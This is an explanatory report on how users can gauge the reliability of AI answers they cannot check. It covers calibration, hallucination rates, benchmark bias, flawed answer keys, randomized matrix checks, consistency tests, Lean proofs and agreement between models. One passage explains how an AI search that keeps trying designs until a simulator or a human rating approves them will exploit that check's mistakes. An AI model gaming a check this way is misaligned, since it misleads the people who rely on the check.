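The company draws up the shortlist using the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest number k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 10% / 1,000, and selects the first k targets. For example, if the 30th p-value is 0.003, it just meets its limit of 30 × 0.0001 = 0.003. If no later p-value meets its own limit, the shortlist has 30 targets.

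Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe an equivalent procedure that is easier to follow. The company removes the lowest-scoring new targets one at a time, and after each removal it estimates how many failures remain. When 30 targets are left, two failures among the 999 tested targets scored this high, so the company should expect about two among the 1,000 new ones. The method adds one for caution, which makes three failures among 30 targets, or 10%, and the company can stop there. Gui and colleagues apply the same idea to text from language models, where the user releases the shortlisted answers and sends the others to human experts.

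The guarantee holds for any scoring system, even a bad one. If the scores were meaningless, the shortlist would usually be empty, so the company would lose opportunities but would not waste money on false leads. The guarantee applies on average over repeated use, so any one shortlist may contain more failures than expected. It also requires the company to choose its scoring method before it looks at the results.

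The method's most important requirement is exchangeability, which means that the tested and new targets must come from the same mixture. If somebody shuffled all 1,999 targets together, nothing about them should reveal which ones the company had already tested.

Real records often fail this condition because people tend to test the candidates they expect to succeed. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates what happens when good candidates are rarer in the new pool than among the tested ones. Suppose 20% of the tested targets failed, but 80% of the new ones would. If 1% of failures get very high scores, 1,000 tested targets contain two such failures and 1,000 new ones contain eight. The method predicts about two in the new pool as well, so it underestimates the number by a factor of four. A shortlist with a stated false discovery rate of 10% can then have a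 true rate close to 40%.

Choi found nearly this result in an experiment on molecules that dissolve well in water. With the same proportions of failures and a promised rate of 10%, 39% of the selected molecules were false discoveries on average. There are two ways to repair the method:

- The company can compare new candidates only with tested failures, and divide by the number of those failures instead of by the number of all tested candidates. The proportion of failures then no longer matters. In Choi's experiment this reduced false discoveries to 4%, but the shortlist contained only 8% of the good molecules, compared with 72% before.
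- The company can test a random sample from the new pool and use only that for comparison. With 500 such tests, the false discovery rate was 7.7%, and the shortlist contained 15% of the good molecules.

The first repair still depends on old and new failures getting similar scores. When Choi drew the old failures unevenly, so that they differed in chemistry from the new ones, the false discovery rate rose to about 21%, compared with about 7% for a random sample. An AI system's new failures can also score differently from old ones, since a system that has learned what good targets look like may propose bad ones that score unusually well. In an extreme case that Choi constructs, the good candidates all score badly, and unusually high scores for just 1.5% of the new failures raise the false discovery rate from the promised 10% to at least 82%.

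### What does a model's stated confidence add?

An honest system's stated confidence is a score that the user gets without any further work. To find out what it is worth, a tester groups the system's checked answers by the confidence it gave and compares each group's confidence with the share that were right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 5 points |
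| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 9 points. This system is overconfident throughout, but a user who has seen the table can correct for it by reading "95%" as 85%.

Since a well-calibrated system can still be uninformative, researchers also use the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have autoimmune encephalitis. A system that gives each patient a 20% chance of having it has a Brier score of 0.16. Another system gives 70% to 20 patients, of whom 14 have the disease, and 7.5% to the other 80, of whom 6 have it. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but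 the second scores 0.10 because it better separates patients who have the disease from those who don't.

The highest confidence levels are the hardest to verify. A system that is 99.9% sure of each of its answers should make about one mistake in a thousand. If a tester checks 300 of these answers and finds no mistakes, they can only conclude that the error rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the expected rate. A firm deciding whether to build something that could kill people is likely to need this level of confidence.

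AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how useful stated confidence can be when it can be checked against many answers. AlphaFold scores its confidence in the local structure around each amino acid, the units that make up a protein, from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and one below 50 means very low. A biologist can rely on the well-predicted core of a protein and ignore a loose end that AlphaFold has drawn almost arbitrarily. A separate measure estimates how well the parts of the protein are placed relative to one another, because AlphaFold may predict two parts correctly but get the angle between them wrong.

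These scores are informative because AlphaFold's developers trained it to predict its own error against structures measured in laboratories. Laboratories keep publishing new structures, so anyone can test the scores on proteins that were not in the training data. But a high score means only that the predicted shape is probably close to the one an experiment would find, not that a drug will bind to the protein or that the protein will still work after a mutation.

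Most questions that people ask language models have no comparable stock of measured answers. Researchers have looked for other sources of confidence, such as whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly or how uncertain its parameters are. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in a network's parameters affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that this method can detect false statements by a chatbot.

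The simplest way for a model to express low confidence is to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. Its accuracy figure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. (The 4.2% that The Next Web reported for GPT-6 Astra was a rate of unfounded statements, so it is not comparable.)

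In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis had measured this rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

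These differences matter a great deal to someone who cannot check the answers. Two models might each answer 60% of questions correctly. On the rest, one gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the other 4%, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first model then gives wrong answers to almost 24% of all questions, so only 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives wrong answers to fewer than 2%, so 97% of its answers are right.

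A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate is not enough by itself. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, from before GPT-6.2 Astra, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Both figures are useful, but they describe factual questions with known answers. A model that declines when it cannot recall a date may still guess when asked how long an alloy will last.

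### Checkable questions are not typical questions

All these methods use checked cases to learn about unchecked ones. They work well when someone chooses at random which cases to check. But for the most important questions in this report, the choice is not random, because some answers go unchecked when nobody can check them. Whatever makes those answers hard to check may also make them hard to get right.

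Suppose experts can check 80% of a system's answers, and a large audit of those finds an error rate of 2%. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (0.8 × 2%), if all the answers they can't check are right, to 21.6%, if all of them are wrong. Auditing more of the checkable answers makes the 2% more precise but hardly narrows this range. To narrow it much, the user has to assume something about the answers nobody can check.

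A common assumption is that checkable and uncheckable questions differ only in ways the user can see. If the uncheckable questions are more often about chemistry, for example, the user can give the checked chemistry questions more weight. This corrects for the difference in subject if checkable and uncheckable chemistry questions are equally difficult. It fails if some kind of question, such as how a new alloy will hold up over sixty years, has no checked examples.

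If cost is the only obstacle, the user can pay to check a few of the expensive cases, chosen at random so that they are exchangeable with the unchecked expensive ones. Suppose 9,000 answers cost $10 each to check and 1,000 cost $10,000 each. Checking everything would cost about $10 million, while checking 60 of each kind would cost about $600,000 and give a separate error rate for the expensive group. This does not work when the obstacle is delay or the lack of a standard of success.

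*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert a day or less. With access to the internet, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest agent solved 21. If these problems were a random sample of some larger set, Astra's error rate on that set would be below about 9%, with 95% confidence.

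The problems are not a random sample of physics. The organisers asked for problems whose known answers were easy to verify but hard to guess, and they converted almost all the answers into numbers so that a program could mark them. Chandra and colleagues note that quantum field theory has many such problems and that other fields have fewer. Physicists also do much of their work before a calculation, such as constructing theories and deciding which questions to ask. In the researchers' experience, which they admit they cannot quantify, the agents are worse at this. When asked for new problems, for example, the agents tend to concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The 98% success rate is therefore a reason to trust an agent's calculation, but not its opinion on whether the calculation was worth doing.

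Tests that use unsolved problems still face this difficulty. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, which have no answer key. Somebody still has to judge the proposed answers, so its designers chose questions on which they could check progress. They acknowledge that this favoured mathematics and the most mathematical parts of physics.

### Does a track record carry over to harder questions?

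One can reasonably argue that an AI that is reliable on answers we can check should also be reliable on those we can't. Hard questions often consist of many easier ones, and a system that reliably gets the parts right may get the whole right too. The mathematician G. H. Hardy made a similar inference about Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, only some of which he could prove.

Small error rates add up over a long argument. If errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time when each step is right 99% of the time, and 90% of the time when each step is right 99.9% of the time. An audit of single steps would need about 3,000 correct answers to establish the higher rate. Systems that correct their own mistakes will do better than this. However, a system that starts from a wrong interpretation of the problem may get every later step right and still reach a false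 conclusion.

The physics results are mixed, but rankings carried over well from checked problems to open ones. With internet access, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved. It also had the highest success rate on the open questions of *OpenProblemBench*, whichever evaluator judged the answers. So a user choosing between two systems for a hard question has some reason to pick the one that did better on easier questions.

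Success rates on checked answers are a less dependable guide to unchecked ones. Astra failed only one problem in TheoPhysEval, which no other agent solved either. Most of the problems asked what follows from an equation, but this one gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. A long record of success on the usual kind of problem would not have predicted the failure, though a single problem is weak evidence and this one also involved some play on the terms in the question.

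A small change to a familiar problem can cause an error. One question asked the agents to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. Anyone who had tested them on the original calculation might have seen correct answers and expected correct answers to the adapted version too.

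A recipient can choose an adviser from a ranking alone, but to decide whether to act on the advice, they need the success rate on questions like the one at hand, because they have to compare a probability with the threshold L/(G + L).

Testers can at least use checked answers to measure how quickly a system's record becomes a less reliable guide as questions get harder. A tester can set aside the hardest questions with known answers, predict the system's accuracy on them from the easier ones, and compare the prediction with the result. Suppose the system gets 98% of one-hour problems right and 95% of one-day problems. If the tester predicts 92% for one-week problems and finds 75%, the easier problems were a poor guide, and there is even less reason to trust a prediction for problems that would take a year. If the tester finds 92%, the trend has held for one-week problems but could still fail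 for longer ones.

The engineering firm could run a similar test using older alloys that have already spent sixty years in salt water. It could give the system only the first few years of measurements for each alloy and compare the system's forecasts with what happened later, provided the system had not seen the later results in training. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that the system can extrapolate over sixty years, but they would not show that the new alloy corrodes in the same way as the old ones.

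### When the answer key is wrong

Every audit compares the system's answers with a key, and the experts who write the key make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's correct answers as wrong. They then went back to the experts who had contributed the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

Other tests have had worse answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 of its physics questions on which a grader had rejected a model's answers. The question or its answer key was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. Removing those 86 questions raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. The researchers also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another test, on condensed matter physics.

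This problem gets worse as AI systems improve. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and the answer key 95% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 6.9% of questions. The system alone will be wrong on 1.9% of questions, the key alone on 4.9%, and both on 0.1%. An auditor who trusted the key would estimate the system's error rate at 6.9%, more than three times the true 2%. In about seven in ten disagreements, the system would be right and the key wrong.

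An audit can also make the system look better than it is if the system and the answer key share a mistake. This can happen when the system learned from the same textbooks as the experts or helped them with their answers. Some contributors to TheoPhysEval used AI tools to solve their own problems. Re-examining only the rejected answers cannot reveal a shared mistake, because an answer that matches a wrong key is marked correct. It also can only raise scores, since no passing answer is reviewed.

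The auditor should therefore ask a second expert to independently re-examine a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. If the second expert solves 60 of the agreed questions from scratch and confirms every answer, the same calculation as before puts the rate of mistakes in the agreed answers below about 5%. That figure excludes mistakes the second expert would also make.

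## What can be tested in one answer without redoing the work?

An audit estimates how often a system is wrong, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. For some questions, a user can test that answer with far less work than it took to produce. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports the answer, as it does for an adviser's endorsement. If right answers always pass and one in ten wrong answers passes, the ratio is ten.

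### A check far cheaper than the work

Much of scientific computing, and most of the arithmetic inside AI systems, consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of whether such a product is right. Suppose a system multiplies matrix A by matrix B and reports the answer C:

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
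| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C (the system's answer) | 20, 21 | 43, 50 |

The top row of C should be 19, 22. A checker who doesn't know this tosses a coin for each column to get a random list of zeros and ones, r, and then compares A(Br) with Cr. To multiply a matrix by a list, you multiply the entries of each row by the matching entries of the list and add them up. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and A(Br) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). Cr is (20 + 21, 43 + 50), which is also (41, 93). The wrong answer passes because one entry is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, so the errors cancel. There are four possible lists:

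| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Fail |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Pass |

Half of the lists expose the error. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, explains why a wrong product of any size has at most a one-in-two chance of passing. If C is wrong, at least one entry of AB − C is not zero. With every other coin toss fixed, changing the toss for that entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in that row by exactly the size of the entry, so the gap can't be zero both times. At least one of the two equally likely tosses therefore exposes the error.

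A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1/2^k chance of passing k rounds if each round uses fresh tosses. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million. A right product always passes, so a single failure proves that the product is wrong.

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a trillion steps by the usual method. One round of the test takes about 300 million, so 20 rounds take about 0.6% as many steps as the multiplication. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the computation used by ten rounds and found that it fell below 1% of that used by the multiplication once the matrices were large enough.

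The test has limits even here:

- It needs randomness. Chen proves that if a method uses no chance and is always right, its cost must grow about as fast with the size of the matrices as the cost of multiplying them.
- The tosses must be fresh. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a conversation in which some of the lists come from the dialogue instead of a coin. If this happens a fifth of the time, a wrong product may pass each round with probability 0.6, and ten rounds with probability 0.6% instead of 0.1%.
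- Computers round their results, so a practical test has to tolerate small differences. In the *Kernel Contracts* measurements, a single error about the size of the tolerance escaped 20 rounds between 17% and 52% of the time.
- The work has to be harder than the check. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves nothing when someone multiplies a matrix by a single list, because the check then takes as long as the calculation.

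*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) generalised the idea to other problems. A program checker takes a question and a program's answer, and either accepts the answer or reports a fault. It must accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a fault if the answer is wrong. It may ask the program more questions, but it must not assume that the replies are right.

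Suppose a program compares two large network diagrams and reports that they show different networks. Confirming this directly would mean ruling out every way of matching the points of one diagram to those of the other. The checker can avoid this by tossing a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffling its labels and asking the program which diagram the shuffled copy came from. If the networks are different, a correct program will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy could have come from either diagram, so the program can only guess and will be wrong half the time. Twenty rounds leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the mistake.

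Passing a check covers only the answer that was checked. According to a project summary on Grantome, formal verification establishes that a program is right on every input before anyone runs it. Both methods need a precise mathematical definition of a right answer, which the engineering firm and the doctor don't have.

### Do related answers fit together?

The doctor can still find out whether the system's answers to related questions are compatible. Suppose it gives her patient a 70% chance of autoimmune encephalitis. In separate conversations, she asks how likely the antibody test is to come back positive, and how likely the disease would be after each result. The system answers 50% for a positive test, 95% for the disease if the test is positive and 25% if it is negative. Those answers imply a probability of

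0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 25% = 60%,

and the system said 70%. At least one of the four numbers is wrong, and the doctor has found this out without waiting ten days for the test. She doesn't know which one it is.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using consistency checks to test AI systems whose individual answers no person can judge. Software engineers had long used a similar method, metamorphic testing, in which they change a program's input and see whether the output changes as it should.

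Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. But when they rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate. Any amateur could have seen that the two scores were incompatible, without being able to play as well as Leela.

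Language models did much worse at forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of pairs. It seriously violated a rule that links conditional probabilities in 59% of tests. In a legal test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 defendants and then altered their criminal records. The model refused bail to 78 defendants but would have granted it if their records had been worse.

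Some apparent inconsistencies are false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reviewed 967 inconsistencies by hand and classified 62% as real faults. Some false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

Newer models are more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on questions like the doctor's, using invented cases with known probabilities. On average, direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 2 percentage points from the answers implied by their other replies. The models almost always passed the simplest checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

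Potash also found that within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, since two incompatible answers can't both be right, but it still lets a user pick out doubtful answers without knowing the truth. Choosing between the incompatible numbers is harder. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was seriously inconsistent, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was better on average. The doctor would need to know her system's record before preferring 60% to 70%.

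### Consistent answers can be false

False answers can be fully consistent with each other. An AI system that learned from hospitals where autoimmune encephalitis is more common could give consistent answers to every question the doctor thought of, and many of them would still be far too high for her own hospital. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that if training has built an error into a model, the model will repeat it in every answer.

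*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten rules of probability. Models that broke the rules less often were generally better forecasters, but the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error varied greatly from rule to rule. It reached 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

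Some consistency rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But it breaks the rule that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, because it answers 50% where the rule requires 25%. A user can therefore learn more from consistency by combining several rules, including some that such a forecaster would break.

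Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them obey particular rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other rules. Similarly, when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a language model with no special training to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1, the results were perfectly consistent but about 4% less accurate. They then trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast while reconciling them, which removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and made the forecasts 9% more accurate. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by less than 3%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from re-examining the evidence.

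Accuracy leads to consistency more dependably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made them more consistent, although the training did not aim for consistency. Comparing models by consistency alone can also mislead. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the most consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes.

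### Testing special cases of a conjecture

The number theorist has a more direct test, because any new term after the twelfth could refute her conjecture by being a perfect square. The first ten million terms have passed, but they are nothing like a random sample of an infinite sequence. They therefore can't show that the error rate is below about one in three million, as an audit of ten million randomly chosen answers with no errors would.

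A conjecture George Pólya proposed in 1919 shows what can go wrong. It concerns how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Pólya conjectured that for any whole number above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 up to it have an odd number of prime factors. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, for example, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8).

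The conjecture holds for the first nine hundred million numbers and first fails at 906,150,257, where the even group leads by one. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, without producing an example. A modern computer could find this failure quickly, but other conjectures first fail at much larger numbers. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the related Mertens conjecture without finding a number at which it fails.

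Checking special cases gives stronger evidence when there is reason to expect any exceptions to appear early. Suppose the terms of the number theorist's sequence roughly double each time and otherwise behave like random numbers. Squares are so rare among large numbers that the chance of finding one after the twelfth term is only about 2%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the next few dozen terms. Computing a hundred terms would then be almost as convincing as computing ten million.

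Now suppose instead that the terms grow slowly, so that the nth term is about n². A random number of that size is a square with probability of about 1/(2n). If only chance mattered, we would expect about one square between the ten-millionth and the hundred-millionth term, and the terms already computed would be little evidence about whether one appears there. But we would also expect about seven squares among the terms already computed, and there are none. That suggests some hidden reason for their absence, which may or may not apply to all later terms.

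The number theorist needs a proof to be sure. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that another of the company's models later proved the formula, and that the physicists working on the problem verified it.

### What does a proof checker guarantee?

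A proof is only useful if it is right, and human referees can spend years checking a long one, as they did with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. AI makes their work harder. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that it can produce polished arguments in which the weak step is hard to spot (Nicholson, 2026, *Terence Tao*). He recommends formal verification with a program such as Lean.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics as computer code. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Even obvious steps need proof. Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao had to look up a formal proof that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

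Because Lean checks every step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. In 2023 Tao divided a proof he had written with three colleagues into pieces of about five lines, and volunteers translated them into Lean. He didn't have to check their work himself. The same applies to a 400-page proof from the number theorist's AI system, however strange its methods.

If Lean accepted the proof, the statement, exactly as written, would follow from the axioms, assuming Lean's core has no bug. She should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, because an author can add new ones or fill a gap with a placeholder. Someone still has to check that the statement matches what she meant.

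Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about this problem. Suppose someone wrote Erdős's conjecture in Lean but forgot to say that the points must all be different. Anyone could then "disprove" it in a few lines by putting half of the points at one spot and the other half at a spot distance 1 away. A hundred points would give 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and n points would give n²/4. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't answer Erdős's question.

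Less visible slips are possible too. Tao's proof kept failing until he specified whether each 3 was a natural number, an integer or a real number. The type can change what a statement means. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because none of them are negative. If the number theorist's sequence involved subtraction, the wrong type could fill it with zeros, which are perfect squares.

A correct statement can be easy to misread. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, by proving that the equations break down. The official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. The two about breakdown allow an outside force to act on the fluid. To learn what such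 a proof means for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, a reader has to check which statement it proves.

Fortunately, a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and for a famous problem, many experts know what it should say. The risk is greater when an AI system has also written the definitions, since a mistake may be in a definition that others depend on. One precaution is to prove some known facts from the same definitions. For example, mathematicians know that the number of pairs at distance 1 among n points can't grow faster than n^(4/3). This would be false under the faulty definition of n points, and trying to prove it would reveal the missing condition. Like other consistency checks, this can expose a bad definition but can't establish that a definition is right.

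### Designs that work for reasons nobody knows

An engineer can test a design without understanding it, even one that no proof checker can certify, such as an anchorage. Engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras did this with wireless chips in work published in 2024. They trained a neural network to predict how a metal pattern on a chip would respond to radio signals, then used it to search for patterns with the response they wanted. The search took minutes and produced irregular shapes that an engineer wouldn't draw. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people can't really understand them. The team built and measured some of the circuits, and they worked.

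The physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari took a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny ripples in space. In 2025 they published dozens of computer-generated designs that outperformed the best human designs in simulation. Some looked senseless at first. One sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring, and the physicists needed months to work out that this reduced noise.

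The two cases differ in how much the tests cover. Measuring a finished chip captures every physical effect present during the test, including those nobody had thought of. It leaves out what happens after ten years of use, at other temperatures, or in mass-produced copies. Nobody has built the new detectors, which would be kilometres long, so the evidence for them comes from simulation.

A simulation contains only the effects that somebody put into it. It might accurately calculate how sensitive a detector would be with every mirror in place, without showing whether engineers could hold the mirrors there or what would happen as the laser heated them. The engineering firm could trust a simulation of the forces on its anchorage's new shape, because engineers understand how metal responds to load. But simulating sixty years of corrosion would require data on how the new alloy behaves in salt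 water, which is what the firm is trying to find out.

The firm can check its simulator against existing anchorages, but those anchorages may not resemble a shape that no engineer would draw. Understanding is valuable here because an engineer who knows why a design works can often identify the conditions in which it would fail, and then test it in them.

### Searching until the check is passed

Passing a check can mean much less when the AI system used that check to choose its answer. So far, the check has come after the answer, but AI systems often try thousands of candidates against a check and hand over one that passes.

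Suppose the firm's simulator passes every good design and 1% of bad ones. What a pass means depends on where the design came from:

| Source of the design | Share of designs that are good | Share of bad designs that pass | Probability that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineers | 10% | 1% | 92% |
| Thousands of rough AI variations | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| AI designs tuned to the simulator | 10% | 50% | 18% |

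The base rate of good designs is much lower among the rough variations, as it would be among the drug company's speculative targets. Even if the system could not produce a good design, 500 attempts would yield at least one pass 99% of the time. The simulator is less informative about the tuned designs, because a search that keeps whatever raises its score will keep designs that benefit from the simulator's mistakes as well as real improvements. The same can happen when the check is a person's approval, as in training on human ratings.

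Some checks stay reliable even when a system keeps trying answers until one passes. A system can try a million proofs in Lean and no wrong one will pass, as long as the system can't change the statement being proved. Freivalds' test is almost as reliable if the checker tosses the coins after seeing each answer. With 20 rounds per answer, the chance that any of 500 wrong products passes is below 0.05%. If the system knew the tosses in advance, it could arrange its errors to cancel out, as they did for the list (1, 1).

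For other checks, the usual remedy is to hold back a second check that the search doesn't use. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research systems need one signal to guide the search and separate evidence to judge the result. It cites an analysis of agents in machine-learning competitions, which chose their final entries by scores on the data they had used while searching. Choosing the entries that did best on hidden test data would have raised their share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from hindsight, since anyone does better by picking winners after the results are in. But it does show that the entry with the best score during a search is often not the best entry.

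The firm's second check could be a load test that passes every good design and 5% of bad ones, with the bad ones passing for reasons unrelated to the simulator's mistakes. Passing this test would raise the chance that a design tuned to the simulator is good from 18% to 82%.

That benefit shrinks each time the firm uses the test. If the firm sent every failure back to the AI system and tested the next attempt, the load test would help choose the design as well as check it. Among 20 bad designs, at least one would pass 64% of the time even if the system learned nothing from the failures, and more often if it learned why each design failed. The firm should therefore decide in advance how many designs it will test, and tell the system as little as possible about the results.

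A check separate from the search can also miss the errors that the search missed. He et al. tested agents that had to discover the laws of simulated physical worlds through experiments. One agent experimented only under mild conditions, where the wrong force law and the right one give the same results. It settled on the wrong law, which still matched every hidden test case to within the measurement noise. More hidden tests of the same kind would not have revealed the error. The benchmark also graded each agent's explanation, which is a different kind of check.

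He and colleagues then gave an agent two running measurements: how badly its current law fitted its own data, and which conditions it had not yet tried. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent without these measurements scored 0.4 for its explanation, below the pass mark of 0.75. With them, it found that its law fitted the data badly, proposed that the particles might differ, and identified all three kinds, scoring 1.0. This was one pair of runs, which the researchers present as an example, not an evaluation.

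## What does agreement between AI models show, and does making them argue help?

A user who can't check an AI model's answer can still ask a second model, as some patients do about their symptoms. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less the user learns from their agreement.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

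Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time. Both are then wrong on 12% of questions (0.2 × 0.6), exactly one is wrong on 16%, and both are right on the remaining 72%. They agree on 84% of questions, and the agreed answer is right on 72/84 of those, or about 86%. If the models are always wrong on the same questions, they never disagree, and an agreed answer is right 80% of the time, the same as an answer from one model.

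The odds that the first model's answer is right are 4 to 1. Agreement from the second model multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is 4 if the models' errors are independent, 1.5 in the middle case and 1 if the models always err together.

This difference can decide whether to act. A target endorsed by the drug company's AI system has odds of 6 to 19 of working, or 24%, and the company needs a 33% chance to justify a development programme. If a second, equally good system independently endorsed the same target, the odds would be multiplied by six again, to 36 to 19, or 65%. But suppose that among the targets the first system has endorsed, the second endorses 75% of those that work and 50% of those that fail. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 9 to 19, or 32%, and the company still should not start the programme.

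### When does a larger panel help?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem, which applies when jurors decide a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

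AI models may fall into both cases, because a model that is right 80% of the time overall can be wrong most of the time on certain questions. Here are two ways this could happen:

- **Trap questions.** One question in nine fools every model. On the others, each model errs 10% of the time, independently.
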